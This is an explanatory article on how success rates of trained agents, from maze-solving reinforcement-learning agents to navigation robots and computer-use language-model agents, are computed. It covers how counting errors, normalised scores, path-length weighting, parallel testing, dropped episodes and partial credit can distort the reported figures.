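# Success rates of trained agents in test environments: how they mislead and what they say about unseen settings

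## What is a success rate, and what does it depend on?

A success rate is the share of attempts in which a trained agent achieves a task's goal. An agent here is a computer program that observes its surroundings, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. Examples include programs that play video games, software that steers a robot arm, and language models that fill in web forms through a browser. Researchers usually test agents in a controlled environment and report the success rate as a single percentage.

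Some readers use that percentage to judge how well the agent did on the test. Others use it to predict how well the agent will do elsewhere, such as in a changed game or in a kitchen that the robot has never entered. Both uses require a correct number for the test that the researchers ran, but prediction also requires that the test result be a good guide to performance in other settings. A faulty count can produce an impossible figure, even one above 100 percent, from which nothing can be concluded about any setting. Even a correct figure of 83 percent on one collection of mazes can be a poor forecast for the next collection.

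### A maze agent and a hundred levels

Suppose a laboratory trains an agent to find its way through mazes. Each maze is a grid of 15 by 15 tiles; some tiles are walls and one is the goal. At every step the agent receives an image of the few tiles in front of it and turns left, turns right or moves forward. The *environment* is the program that keeps track of the walls, moves the agent and returns the next image. A single maze is a *level*. A generator, a piece of code that places walls at random, can produce any number of levels.

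The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In most current agents the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the agent reaches the goal more often. An *episode* is one attempt at one level. It starts at the reset and ends with success, failure or a time limit, which the laboratory sets at 250 steps.

For the test, the laboratory generates 100 new levels and runs one episode on each. After each episode, a *success check* marks it as a success or a failure. Here the check is a line of code that compares the agent's position with the goal's; in other tests it may be a written rule, a human judge or another language model. The check marks 83 episodes as successes, so the laboratory reports a success rate of 83 percent.

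The *harness* is the software around the agent during the test. A maze agent's harness just starts episodes, enforces the limit of 250 steps and tallies the marks. A language-model agent's harness does far more. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes the language model itself as having no memory between calls and no ability to act on its own; the harness passes the model's requests to the tools and manages what input the model receives at each step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that runs an agent through a set of test tasks, collects the results and computes the summary statistics. The word "harness" therefore covers both the software that operates the agent and the software that runs the test, and either can change the final percentage.

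Training, too, involves chance. The network starts from random numbers, and the agent's early, half-random moves determine which experiences it learns from. The *training seed* is the number that fixes these random draws. With another seed, the same procedure yields a different agent. (Generators use seeds as well, but a level's seed picks the maze and has no bearing on which agent walks through it.)

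### From marks to a rate

Let S equal 1 if the success check marks an episode as a success, and 0 if it does not. The true success rate is the expected value of S:

p = E[S]

An expected value is the average that would emerge over endlessly many episodes. This one averages over everything that can differ from one episode to the next: the level, the environment's randomness (a floor on which the agent sometimes slips, say) and the agent's own randomness, since many policies pick their actions by a weighted lottery. Nobody can run endlessly many episodes, so the reported rate is an estimate:

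reported rate = successes / episodes = 83 / 100

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, break the true rate into two stages. Hold the agent, the harness, the environment and the grader fixed. Each task x then has its own probability of success for that agent, ρ(x), and the overall rate is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each task comes up:

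p = Σ P(x) · ρ(x)

For example, an agent might face two tasks, a hard one at which it succeeds with probability 0.2 and an easy one at which it succeeds with probability 0.8. If the hard task comes up three times in four, the overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If the easy task comes up three times in four instead, the rate nearly doubles to 0.65, even though the agent is the same.

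The formula also shows that if neither the maze nor the policy involves chance, repeating the test on the same 100 levels will give 83 successes every time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that outcomes for language-model agents varied between runs even at temperature zero, the setting at which the model should always choose its most likely next word, because both the environment and the software that runs the model add variation.

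This matters more in some tests than in others. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The agent earned full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and on six tasks in none, so nearly every ρ(x) for that agent seems to be close to 1 or 0. By contrast, Wiedmann and colleagues tested coding agents on astronomy and genomics tasks and found that about 54 percent of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration.

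It is also ambiguous whether the 83 percent estimates the agent's success rate on those 100 mazes or on all the mazes the generator could produce. Milletarì and Kundu point out that these are different targets. Running more episodes on the same 100 mazes can make the estimate for those mazes as precise as needed. But even knowing the agent's exact success rate on the 100 mazes would leave uncertainty about the mazes that weren't drawn, and more episodes can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of mazes.

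### Four choices behind the number

A reported success rate depends on what counts as success, which episodes are counted, which levels the testers sample and which trained agent they test. Changing any one of these can change the rate.

A success rate depends on how success is checked, even when the check looks trivial. In the OSWorld runs, the average score was 90.82 percent, but that includes partial credit for partly completed tasks. If only full credit counts as success, the agent succeeded in 218 of 250 attempts, or 87.2 percent. The rate also depends on the instructions. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes tasks whose instructions omit a file's location even though the grading depends on it. Failure on such a task reflects a wrong guess about what the grader required and is not evidence of a lack of skill.

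The definition of success also includes a time limit. In *PACE*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained real maze agents, much like the invented one, on grids of 15 by 15 tiles. On PerfectMaze, a family of generated mazes, the agents solved 35.9 percent of episodes with a limit of 250 steps. On the largest version, 51 by 51 tiles, the same agents solved 72.3 percent with a limit of 3,000 steps. A bigger maze should be harder, so the longer limit is the most likely explanation for the higher rate, but the comparison can't confirm this because the maze size changed too.

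A success rate also depends on which episodes are counted. Suppose the simulator froze in five of the 100 maze episodes, and the laboratory counted all five among its 17 failures. Leaving them out would raise the success rate from 83 percent to 87.4 percent (83 successes in 95 episodes). Either rule is defensible if the laboratory states it. Wiedmann and colleagues, for instance, give no score to a run in which the agent fails to submit an answer in time, so an average of their scores covers only the runs that finished.

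The way levels are drawn determines the weights P(x) in the formula, and it can change the success rate drastically. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, studied mazes that contain a locked door and a key. When a generator places these at random, the agent can usually reach the goal without opening the door. The door blocks the way in only a very small subset of mazes, where the agent must fetch the key first. An agent that had never learned to use a key could therefore score well on random levels, but it would fail every one of the paper's test levels, which were hand-designed mazes altered so that the agent had to unlock the door.

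An average success rate can hide levels that an agent always fails. An agent that always solves 90 of 100 levels and never solves the other ten has an average rate of 90 percent but a rate of zero on its hardest tenth. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures success on the levels where an agent does worst. The agents of Yuan and colleagues averaged 82.8 percent over 12 test levels, but they solved one level in every episode and another, a long corridor, in 53 percent of episodes.

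In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) compare testing trained agents to testing rats in a maze. An agent is like one rat, and the training procedure is like a subspecies. The individuals it produces differ by nature (the random numbers the network starts with) and by nurture (the experience each one gets), so a single run by one agent is not enough to describe the training procedure.

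Yuan and colleagues trained ten agents, each with a different random seed. On a simple level with four rooms, the agents did about equally well, with a mean success rate of 95.7 percent and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On one of the levels with sixteen rooms, the mean was 72.8 percent and the standard deviation was 44.1 points. That is nearly the largest standard deviation possible with such a mean, and it can arise only if almost every agent solved the level either nearly always (roughly seven agents) or nearly never (roughly three). A laboratory that had trained only one agent would have reported a success rate near 100 percent or near zero, depending on the seed, and could not have known that another seed might give the opposite result.

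When a language-model agent is tested, the harness is part of what is being tested. Wiedmann and colleagues varied five parts of an agent's configuration: the information it received about the task, its use of written reasoning, the instructions to check its own work, its time budget and the underlying model. Information had the largest effect, larger than that of the time budget or model size. Extra time helped only agents that had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. A success rate attributed to a model alone is therefore incomplete, because it also depends on the harness and everything the testers told the agent.

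### Training levels, new levels and levels from elsewhere

The laboratory in the example tested its agent on new mazes. For a long time, the normal practice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, was to test agents in the same environments they had trained in. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) notes that widely used benchmarks did this, and that the resulting policies often failed when the environment was slightly adjusted. An agent can achieve a high success rate on its training mazes by memorising a route through each one.

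Testing on new levels from the same generator rules out that explanation. These levels are *in-distribution*, meaning that the agent hasn't seen them but they come from the same range of situations, with the same frequencies, as the training levels. For example, the standard protocol for Procgen, OpenAI's suite of simple video games, trains an agent on 200 generated levels of a game and then tests it on the full range of levels the generator can produce.

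Levels from outside that range are *out-of-distribution*. Whether a level is in-distribution depends on how it was made, not on whether the agent has seen it before. For the example agent, a new maze of 15 by 15 tiles from the generator used in training is in-distribution. A maze of 51 by 51 tiles is out-of-distribution, and so is one that a person designed around a feature that random walls almost never produce, such as a long corridor.

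New test levels can differ from the training levels by a little or a lot. Kirk and colleagues classify tests by which features vary, which for a maze might be its size and number of walls. A test can combine values that the agent met only separately in training, push one feature beyond its training range, or push all of them beyond it at once. Kirk and colleagues expect difficulty to grow with the number of features outside the training range. Building such a test requires a generator that controls each feature separately. If a single seed determines everything about a level, testers can choose little more than the number of training levels, and they cannot say in what way a given test level was new.

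A common summary of such tests is the generalisation gap, which is the agent's performance on training levels minus its performance on test levels. If the maze agent solved 95 percent of its training mazes and 83 percent of the new ones, its gap is 12 percentage points. Kirk and colleagues recommend the gap only as a supplement to the test result, for two reasons. The gap shrinks if the test levels happen to be easier than the training levels, and it is about zero for an agent that moves at random, because that agent does equally badly on both.

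## How can a success rate exceed 100 percent?

A share of episodes cannot pass 100 percent. Each episode adds 1 to the total and either 0 or 1 to the successes, so the successes can at most equal the total. If a report gives a success rate of 105 or 120 percent, either someone made a counting error or the figure isn't a share of episodes. It may instead compare the agent with a reference, such as a human player's score. (The margin of error around a high rate can also extend past 100 percent, but that comes from the formula for the margin.)

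An impossible figure at least attracts attention. The same counting errors also produce figures below 100 percent, and those look like ordinary results.

### Counting events instead of episodes

A success rate can exceed 100 percent if the evaluation code counts the same success more than once. Suppose the maze environment returns a success flag at every step, 1 if the agent is on the goal and 0 if it isn't, and a successful agent stands on the goal for three steps before the episode ends. The evaluation code should record one result per episode. If it instead adds up all the flags and divides by the number of episodes, then with 40 successes in 100 episodes the flags add up to 120, and the success rate is 120 percent.

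Somebody will probably notice that. But if the agent succeeds in only 25 episodes, the same code counts 75 flags and reports 75 percent, a respectable result for an agent that fails three times in four. The general relation is:

reported rate = true rate × average number of flags per successful episode

With three flags per success, the reported rate exceeds 100 percent only when the true rate is above one third. The bug can therefore go unnoticed until a weak agent improves.

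Event counting can also reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose agents can end an episode with a stop command. One agent solves 60 of 100 mazes and stops as soon as it arrives, which gives 60 flags. Another solves 30 but waits on the goal for three steps each time, which gives 90 flags, so the worse agent appears to have the higher success rate.

Some measures deliberately count events rather than episodes, and they are sound as long as the denominator counts events too. In *Towards Embodied Air-Ground Cooperative Object Search*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested simulated teams of one drone and one ground vehicle that search a city for a particular parked car. The ground vehicle may inspect several places before it confirms that it has found the car. In a test of 300 episodes, one agent made 567 inspections and judged 525 correctly, confirming the right car 113 times and correctly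 moving on 412 times. Its accuracy per inspection was 525/567, or 92.6 percent, while its success rate per episode was 113/300, or 37.7 percent. Dividing the 525 correct judgements by the 300 episodes would have given 175 percent.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Yu and colleagues trained the agent further on examples of the task, its success rate rose to 57 percent but its accuracy per inspection fell to 78.4 percent. The retrained agent made only 222 inspections, and just three of them were correct rejections, which had made up most of the earlier agent's score. It found the car much more often, but anyone who mistook accuracy per inspection for a success rate would have preferred the earlier agent.

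### Successes from outside the denominator

The second counting error is to take the successes from one set of episodes and the total from another. Suppose a laboratory suspects that some of its 100 random mazes have no route to the goal. It runs a reference solver, a separate program that searches for a route, and the solver finds one in 60 mazes. The agent then solves 63 of the 100. If the report counts only the solver's 60 mazes as solvable and divides the agent's 63 successes by 60, the success rate is 105 percent.

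The rate exceeds 100 percent because the solver missed some routes, perhaps by stopping its search after a fixed time. Say the agent solved 57 of the 60 mazes on the solver's list and six others. The laboratory could correctly report that the agent solved 63 percent of all 100 mazes, or 95 percent of those on the list. The figure of 105 percent comes from dividing all 63 successes by the 60 mazes on the list. The same calculation could give a weaker agent a rate that looks normal. An agent with 39 successes on the list and six outside it would appear to have a rate of 75 percent, although it solved only 65 percent of the mazes on the list.

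An agent can succeed in an episode that a check has ruled impossible. *StopWatch* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that must find a named kind of object, such as a towel, in a simulated home and stop beside it. The researchers removed faulty episodes from several existing tests, including those in which their software found no valid stopping place or no path from the start. They did this without considering any agent's results, and two older agents had succeeded in 16 of the removed episodes. Those agents had used their own simulated robot bodies, whereas the path check relied on a map of where a robot could move under the new test's settings, and one robot may be able to reach a goal that another cannot.

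Sixteen episodes make little difference to the rates, but the exclusions as a whole were large enough to mislead a careless reader. They shrank one test from 3,000 episodes to 2,309. In an experiment on the full 3,000, Liu and colleagues told an agent at each step which objects were in view and how far away the goal was. The agent succeeded in 2,679 episodes, which they correctly report as 89.3 percent. Dividing that count by the cleaned total would give 2,679/2,309, or 116 percent. The same mistake would raise the success rate of an agent without this help (1,569 successes) from 52.3 percent to a plausible 68 percent.

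Episodes that break down for technical reasons carry the same risk. Yu and colleagues classify every episode as a success, a failure by the agent, or a fault in the test facility. They leave facility faults out of both the successes and the total, so their rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

### Scores relative to a human or an expert

Some figures above 100 percent contain no error. Researchers who train agents on video games often report a *human-normalised score*, because raw points mean different things in different games:

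human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "agent", "random" and "human" stand for the points earned by the trained agent, an agent that presses buttons at random and a human player. A score of 0 percent means that the agent matches random play, and 100 percent means that it matches the human. An agent that earns more points than the human scores above 100 percent, with no upper limit. If random play earns 200 points, the human earns 1,200 and the agent earns 2,700, the score is 2,500/1,000, or 250 percent. An agent that does worse than random play gets a negative score.

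The size of such a score depends heavily on the denominator, which is the gap between the human's score and that of random play. In a game where the human earns 220 points and random play earns 200, an agent with 300 points gets 500 percent. One such game can dominate an average. An agent that scores 50 percent on nine games and 2,000 percent on a tenth has a mean of 245 percent, even though it plays worse than the human in nine of the ten games. The median of 50 percent describes the agent's performance better.

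A normalised score can also be calculated from success rates. Liu and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert, a program that explores a home until it can approach the goal. Under the original rules of the test, the expert succeeded in 71.7 percent of episodes, and an agent with perfect information about the objects in view and the goal's distance succeeded in 72.6 percent. The agent did slightly better than the expert, so its score relative to the expert was 101 percent. On the cleaned episodes with a corrected success check, the expert succeeded in 96.1 percent and the agent in 91.6 percent, so the relative score fell to 95 percent. A normalised score can thus change because the reference did better or worse under new rules.

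A low percentage can mislead for the same reason. Yu and colleagues also report a score that divides each success by the number of calls the agent made to its language model. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52.3 percent of episodes but got 3.51 percent on this score. The lower figure also reflects the number of calls, so it doesn't mean that the agent succeeded in one episode out of 28.

### Success weighted by path length

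Robot navigation has its own widely used reference score. In 2018 a working group tried to bring order to a field with a great many task definitions and test procedures, some of them incompatible, and Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, published its recommendations. The score they recommended is *success weighted by path length*, or SPL. It gives full credit for a success by the shortest route and partial credit for a success by a detour:

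SPL = (1/N) Σ S · l / max(p, l)

N is the number of episodes. For each episode, S is 1 or 0 as before, l is the length of the reference path from the start to the goal, p is the length of the path the agent took, and max(p, l) is the greater of the two lengths. A failed episode scores 0, however short the path. If the agent reaches the goal after 20 m and the reference path is 10 m, the episode scores 10/20, or 0.5.

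*SmallPlan* (2025), which uses SPL to test a path planner, repeats worked examples from Anderson and colleagues. An agent that succeeds in half of its episodes, always by the best route, has an SPL of 0.5. So does an agent that succeeds every time but always travels twice as far as necessary. An agent that succeeds half the time and travels twice as far as necessary in every episode has an SPL of 0.25. Because very different agents can have the same SPL, it should be reported with the plain success rate.

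The max in the formula matters only when the agent's path is shorter than the reference path. If l is the shortest possible length, this never happens, and the formula could divide l by p. But suppose the reference path is 10 m long and the agent reaches the goal in 8 m. Without the max, the episode scores 10/8, or 1.25. If the agent does this in eight episodes out of ten and fails in the other two, its SPL is (8 × 1.25)/10 = 1, or 100 percent. With nine such successes and one failure, it would be 112.5 percent.

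With the max, no episode can score more than 1, so SPL can equal the success rate but never exceed it. In the example, both are 0.8. It also matters that the cap applies to each episode rather than to the average. If two successful episodes score 1.25 and 0.75, their average is a perfect 1, and capping the average would change nothing. Capping each episode lowers the first score to 1 and the average to 0.875, so a shortcut in one episode can't cancel out a detour in another.

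### Why an agent can beat the reference path

Reference paths are often longer than the shortest possible path because of how researchers compute them. Many navigation tests reduce a home to a *navigation graph*, a set of fixed viewpoints and the connections between them (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026, *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*). There, an agent jumps from one viewpoint to the next, whereas in a continuous environment it can move through any open space. The shortest path along the graph may zigzag across a room that an agent in a continuous environment can cross in a straight line.

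Krantz and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments*. They had moved a set of routes from a navigation graph into continuous space, and they worried that SPL would penalise an agent for following the original routes. So they scored a program that knew the map and took the shortest path through every point of the original route. Its SPL was 0.968 over all the routes, so the graph routes were only slightly longer than necessary on average, and they concluded that SPL remained valid. The same result indicates that if the graph routes served as references and the formula had no cap, an agent that always took the true shortest path would average slightly more than 1.03.

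A coarser graph can produce a larger excess. If a planner can move only north, south, east and west, its shortest path to a point 5 m east and 5 m north is 10 m long. A robot that cuts diagonally across an open floor travels about 7.1 m, so without a cap it would score 1.41.

Errors in measuring the agent's path can also raise the score. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a set of 180 tasks in the video game Minecraft, calculates its reference paths on a grid with half-block spacing and a simplified model of movement. It estimates the agent's path by drawing straight lines between positions recorded about once per second. These lines leave out any curve or detour between the positions, so the estimate can be too short but, if the positions are accurate, never too long. The benchmark caps each task's contribution at 1.

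Scores based on time have the same problem. In *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021) objected that the shortest path is not always the fastest, because a wheeled robot may be quicker on a wide curve than on a tight route that forces it to stop and turn. Their score replaces the two path lengths with the fastest possible time and the agent's time, and it keeps the max. But the fastest time is harder to calculate than the shortest distance. Their planner samples random positions and approaches the best solution only as the number of positions grows, and one of its steps overestimates the time between two positions. An excellent agent could therefore beat the planner's fastest time.

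Sometimes the reference is what a person or another program managed to do. Marsal, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack*, tested a wheeled robot among trees, rocks and high grass. They obtained each reference path by steering the robot to the goal by remote control as efficiently as they could. A person can miss a shortcut, so these paths may not be the shortest. The robot's own path can also be shorter than the reference because a run succeeds if the robot stops within 2 m of the goal. If a person steers the robot 10 m in a straight line to the goal, the robot can later follow the same line, stop after 8 m and still succeed.

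The SPL formula published by Marsal and colleagues has no max, so such a run would earn 1.25. Their results show no sign that this happened. The highest SPL they report is 0.83, in two settings where the robot always succeeded, and no SPL is higher than the corresponding success rate. One likely reason is that the robot usually took longer routes than the human driver. In the hardest simulated environment, for instance, the driver went through high grass that the robot treated as an obstacle.

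Some individual runs could still have scored above 1 despite these averages, and only the per-run results would show whether any did. In one setting the robot succeeded in four runs out of ten and had an SPL of 0.35, so the four successful runs scored about 3.5 in total. Four runs at 0.875 would produce that total, and so would one at 1.1 and three at 0.8.

An agent that has to search for an object does not know the object's location and cannot be expected to take the shortest path. Liu and colleagues therefore report a second version of SPL, which uses the exploring expert's longer path as a fairer reference. On the cleaned test of 2,309 episodes, this change raises their agent's score from 36.5 to 50.7 percent, although the agent's behaviour is the same. However, an agent that happens to look in the right room first can easily take a shorter path than the expert.

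### Capping the score or flagging the episode

A cap is useful when the reference is only approximate, because it prevents small measurement errors from adding credit and unusually short paths from making up for failures. But it can also hide errors in the reference paths, since a value above 1 may be the only visible sign of them.

Suppose a mistake in a map makes every reference path twice as long as the true shortest path. In one episode, the shortest path is 10 m, the reference path is 20 m and the agent takes a 15 m route. With a cap, the agent scores 1. If this happens in every successful episode, the SPL equals the success rate and the agent appears to take the shortest path whenever it succeeds. Without a cap, each success would score 1.33, and the researchers would have a reason to inspect the map.

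Yu and colleagues chose a strict alternative. Their formula includes the max, but they also treat the SPL for the whole test as invalid if any successful route is shorter than the reference route. This makes sense for their benchmark because the ground vehicle and the program that calculates the reference use the same road network, and the reference route is the shortest one to a position from which the vehicle may confirm the target. No valid route can be shorter, so a shorter one is evidence of a fault that may have affected other episodes. They also refuse to drop only that episode. Dropping it would remove a success from the results and leave the cause in place. They report an SPL for every agent, which implies, under their rule, that no successful route was shorter than the reference.

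The same rule would make little sense for a reference path that came from a human driver or an exploring program. Agents can be expected to beat such a reference sometimes, and one good run would void the whole score. It is better to cap each episode's score and report how often the agent beat the reference and by how much. A few paths 1 percent shorter than the reference probably reflect rounding or position sampling. If a third of the paths are 25 percent shorter, the references need to be checked.

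Capping the rate at 100 percent does not fix a counting error. If an agent succeeded in 40 of 100 episodes but its rate was calculated as 120 percent, the cap would replace an obviously wrong figure with a perfect score.

### Checks that catch these errors

The most useful safeguard is a table with one row per episode that gives an identifier, the outcome and, for navigation, the two path lengths. Event counting shows up as repeated identifiers or as an outcome other than 0 or 1. To detect mismatched sets, the testers can list every success whose identifier is missing from the denominator. Such a list would have contained the 16 successes that Liu and colleagues found among their excluded episodes.

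Readers without access to the table can still check whether the published counts add up. For the agent with 2,679 successes, Liu and colleagues also report 139 episodes in which it reached the goal area but ran out of time and 182 in which it never got there, for a total of 3,000. The number of episodes also limits which percentages are possible. With 300 episodes, a success rate of 37.67 percent is possible (113 successes), but 37.5 percent is not, because it would require 112.5 successes. If SPL is higher than the success rate, either the SPL formula has no cap or the two figures come from different episodes.

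None of these comparisons would show that the 75 percent in the maze example is false if the report gave only the percentage. The laboratory can catch the error by running a scripted agent with a known result through the same evaluation code. A script that follows a valid route to the goal in every maze should have a success rate of exactly 100 percent, and if it follows the reference path, its SPL should be 1. The faulty code counts three flags per success, so it would report 300 percent for the script, however weak the trained agent is.

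## How do the rules of counting change the number?

Even when evaluation code has no errors, testers must decide at what moment a success counts, which episodes to keep, how much credit an unfinished task earns and what software the agent may use. Two laboratories that decide differently can both test the same agent correctly and report very different success rates.

### Success at any moment or at the end

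In the maze example, an episode ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal, so the agent has no chance to leave it. Suppose the laboratory instead lets every episode run for the full 250 steps. The agent reaches the goal in 83 of 100 mazes, but in 20 of those it is no longer there at step 250. The success rate is 83 percent if success means reaching the goal at any point, but 63 percent if it means being on the goal at the end.

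Metaworld, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, uses the any-time rule. Its environments return a success flag at every step, and according to Metaworld's *Evaluation*, an episode is a success if the flag is 1 at any point. The sample code adds one success the first time the flag is 1, then stops the episode. This prevents the double counting described earlier, but it also leaves out what the arm would have done next. An arm that pushes an object onto its target and would have knocked it off a second later counts the same as one that would have left it there.

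Researchers in robot navigation often report both versions. Wang and colleagues define the ordinary success rate as the share of episodes in which the agent stops close enough to the goal, typically within 3 m, and the *oracle success rate* as the share in which it comes that close at any step, as if a perfect adviser had told it when to stop. They read a large gap between the two as a sign that the agent has trouble knowing when to stop. For the maze agent above, the gap is 20 points.

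The oracle success rate counts an episode as a success if the agent is within 3 m of the goal at any moment, including the last, so it can never be lower than the success rate at the end of the same episodes. A longer time limit can raise the oracle rate but not lower it, provided the agent behaves the same way under both limits. With enough time, an agent that wanders through every room of a home will pass within 3 m of almost any goal, even if it ignores its instructions. A high oracle success rate alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent understood where to go.

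The right rule depends on the task. One moment of contact is enough if a robot has to press a doorbell, but a glass it puts on a shelf should still be there when the robot moves away.

### Why parallel testing favours short episodes

Testers often run many copies of an environment at once to save time. Each copy starts a new episode as soon as the previous one ends, and the testers stop once they have recorded the number of episodes they wanted. If successes and failures differ in length, this procedure gives the wrong success rate.

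Take an agent that succeeds in exactly half of its episodes. A success takes 10 steps, and a failure runs until the time limit at step 100. The laboratory runs 100 copies and records the first 100 episodes to finish. At step 10, about 50 copies report a success and start again. Half of those succeed again by step 20, which adds 25 successes, and the next round adds 12.5. By step 90, the expected number of successes is

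100 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … + 1/512) = 99.8

No failure can finish before step 100, so the laboratory has recorded about 100 successes and no failures for an agent with a true success rate of 50 percent.

The 99.8 is an average, and the number of successes varies between tests with a standard deviation of about 14. In about half of all tests, the hundredth success comes before any failure ends, so the reported rate is 100 percent. In the other half, the remaining recorded episodes are failures that time out at step 100. The reported rate averages about 94 percent over many tests. If the laboratory recorded only the first 50 episodes to finish, it would report 100 percent almost every time.

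The missing failures are in the episodes that were still running when the laboratory stopped, and they matter less as the laboratory records more episodes. With 100 copies, at most 100 episodes that have started can be missing from the count. Half of all episodes that start are successes, so if the laboratory records N episodes, the recorded successes average at most (N + 100)/2. The average reported rate is therefore at most 55 percent with 1,000 recorded episodes and 50.5 percent with 10,000.

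A better solution is to fix the number of episodes for each copy before the test begins. The evaluation function in Stable-Baselines3, a widely used reinforcement-learning library, does this to remove bias, according to the library's *Evaluation Helper*. In the example, each of the 100 copies would run one episode, and the laboratory would wait for all of them to finish. The expected rate would then be 50 percent. The wait is short here because every episode ends by step 100, but some copies sit idle while the slow ones finish.

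The bias can also make the success rate too low. *Evaluation*, a guide to testing agents trained on a changing selection of tasks, warns against saving the first ten results from parallel environments, because the shorter episodes probably earned lower scores. This happens in games where a bad player dies early. If failures in the example took 10 steps and successes took 100, the same procedure would give an average success rate of about 6 percent for an agent that succeeds half the time.

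### Dropped and disputed episodes

Testers sometimes have to leave out an episode because the simulator froze or a recording is missing. Whether this distorts the success rate depends on why the episode was lost. A power cut affects good and bad attempts alike, so leaving out the interrupted episodes does little harm. But a robot arm that slams into a table may crash the simulator, and then the dropped episodes are mostly failures. Leaving out time-outs can also inflate the rate. If an agent succeeds in 60 episodes, fails in 20 and runs out of time in 20, its rate rises from 60 to 75 percent when the time-outs are left out.

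Readers can judge how dropped episodes affect the success rate only if the report states how many the testers dropped and why. The report should also give the rate twice, first with every missing or disputed episode scored as a failure and then with every one scored as a success. In the maze example, where the simulator froze in five of 100 episodes, the laboratory could report 87.4 percent for the other 95 and add that the rate over all 100 mazes lies between 83 and 88 percent. The gap between the two bounds equals the share of episodes in doubt, so five missing episodes in 100 can change the result by at most five points.

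In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method for a robot policy that they tested on 10,030 altered versions of its training tasks. Each version should have had one result, but 101 had duplicates, and for three of those, one result was a success and the other a failure. They kept the most recent result and counted 8,027 successes, or 80.03 percent. Scoring all three disputed cases as failures gives 80.01 percent, and scoring them as successes gives 80.04 percent, so the choice of which result to keep makes almost no difference.

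Keeping the latest result inflates the success rate if testers rerun only the failures, because the agent gets a second chance at every task it failed. An agent with a true rate of 60 percent would fail 40 of 100 episodes, succeed in about 24 of the reruns and score about 84 percent. Reruns are sound if the reason for them is unrelated to the outcome. In another of their tests, Ma and colleagues had to repeat 19 tasks because the software could not access one of the models that the policy needed, and they used one complete result per task. They ask researchers who release a robot policy to report retries and exclusion rules along with the scores.

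The success check may also be wrong, which puts an episode's result in doubt. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 episodes that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They concluded that 16 were successes, seven came from broken tasks and five remained unclear. One broken task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

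Rechecking recorded failures can change a success rate by several points. If an agent has 600 recorded successes and 400 recorded failures, then at the proportions Dong and colleagues found, about 43 of the failures would become successes and 19 would be removed as broken tasks. The success rate would rise from 60 to 65.5 percent, or to 66.9 percent if the 13 or so unclear cases were also successes.

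This correction is only an illustration, because the share of wrong verdicts varied between benchmarks from none in 24 to five in 23. It is also one-sided, because Dong and colleagues sampled only recorded failures. An audit of this kind can raise an agent's score by finding successes that a check missed, but it can't lower the score by finding failures that a check wrongly passed.

### Partial credit and finished tasks

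Under pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that did nothing on a long task would get the same mark as one that did nearly everything but missed a final check. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) therefore awards partial credit, examining the final state of the computer at an average of 27 checkpoints per task. This benchmark, from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across emails and bank records. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task.

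*RSIAgent* (2026) contains the formulas for the two resulting scores. Each task i has a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, and N is the number of tasks:

partial score = Σ sᵢ / N

binary score = (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

The binary score is a success rate as defined in the first section. It cannot be higher than the partial score, because a finished task adds 1 to both sums and an unfinished task can add only to the partial sum.

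Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result in *OSWorld 2.0*, with a partial score of 54.8 percent and a binary score of 20.6 percent. The tasks it didn't finish therefore earned about 43 percent of full credit on average.

The gap between the two scores is wider on long tasks because full completion requires every part to be right. If a task had 27 equally weighted checkpoints and an agent had a 95 percent chance of passing each one, independently of the others, its partial score would average 95 percent, but it would complete the whole task only 25 percent of the time (0.95²⁷). Real checkpoints aren't independent, but the results show the same tendency. None of the models in the researchers' comparison completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

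Partial and binary scores can rank agents differently. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 4.7 nearly tied on partial score, with 49.5 and 48.9 percent, but their binary scores were 13.0 and 18.2 percent. Opus 4.7 finished more tasks, while GPT-5.5 earned more credit on tasks it left unfinished. A user who needs the expense claim submitted would prefer Opus 4.7. A developer who wants to know whether a weak agent is making progress learns more from the partial score.

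Two of the binary scores, 20.6 and 18.2 percent, can't come from a single complete run of 108 tasks. For example, 22 completions give 20.4 percent and 23 give 21.3, with no possible score in between. Either a few tasks are missing from those results or the figures are averages over several runs.

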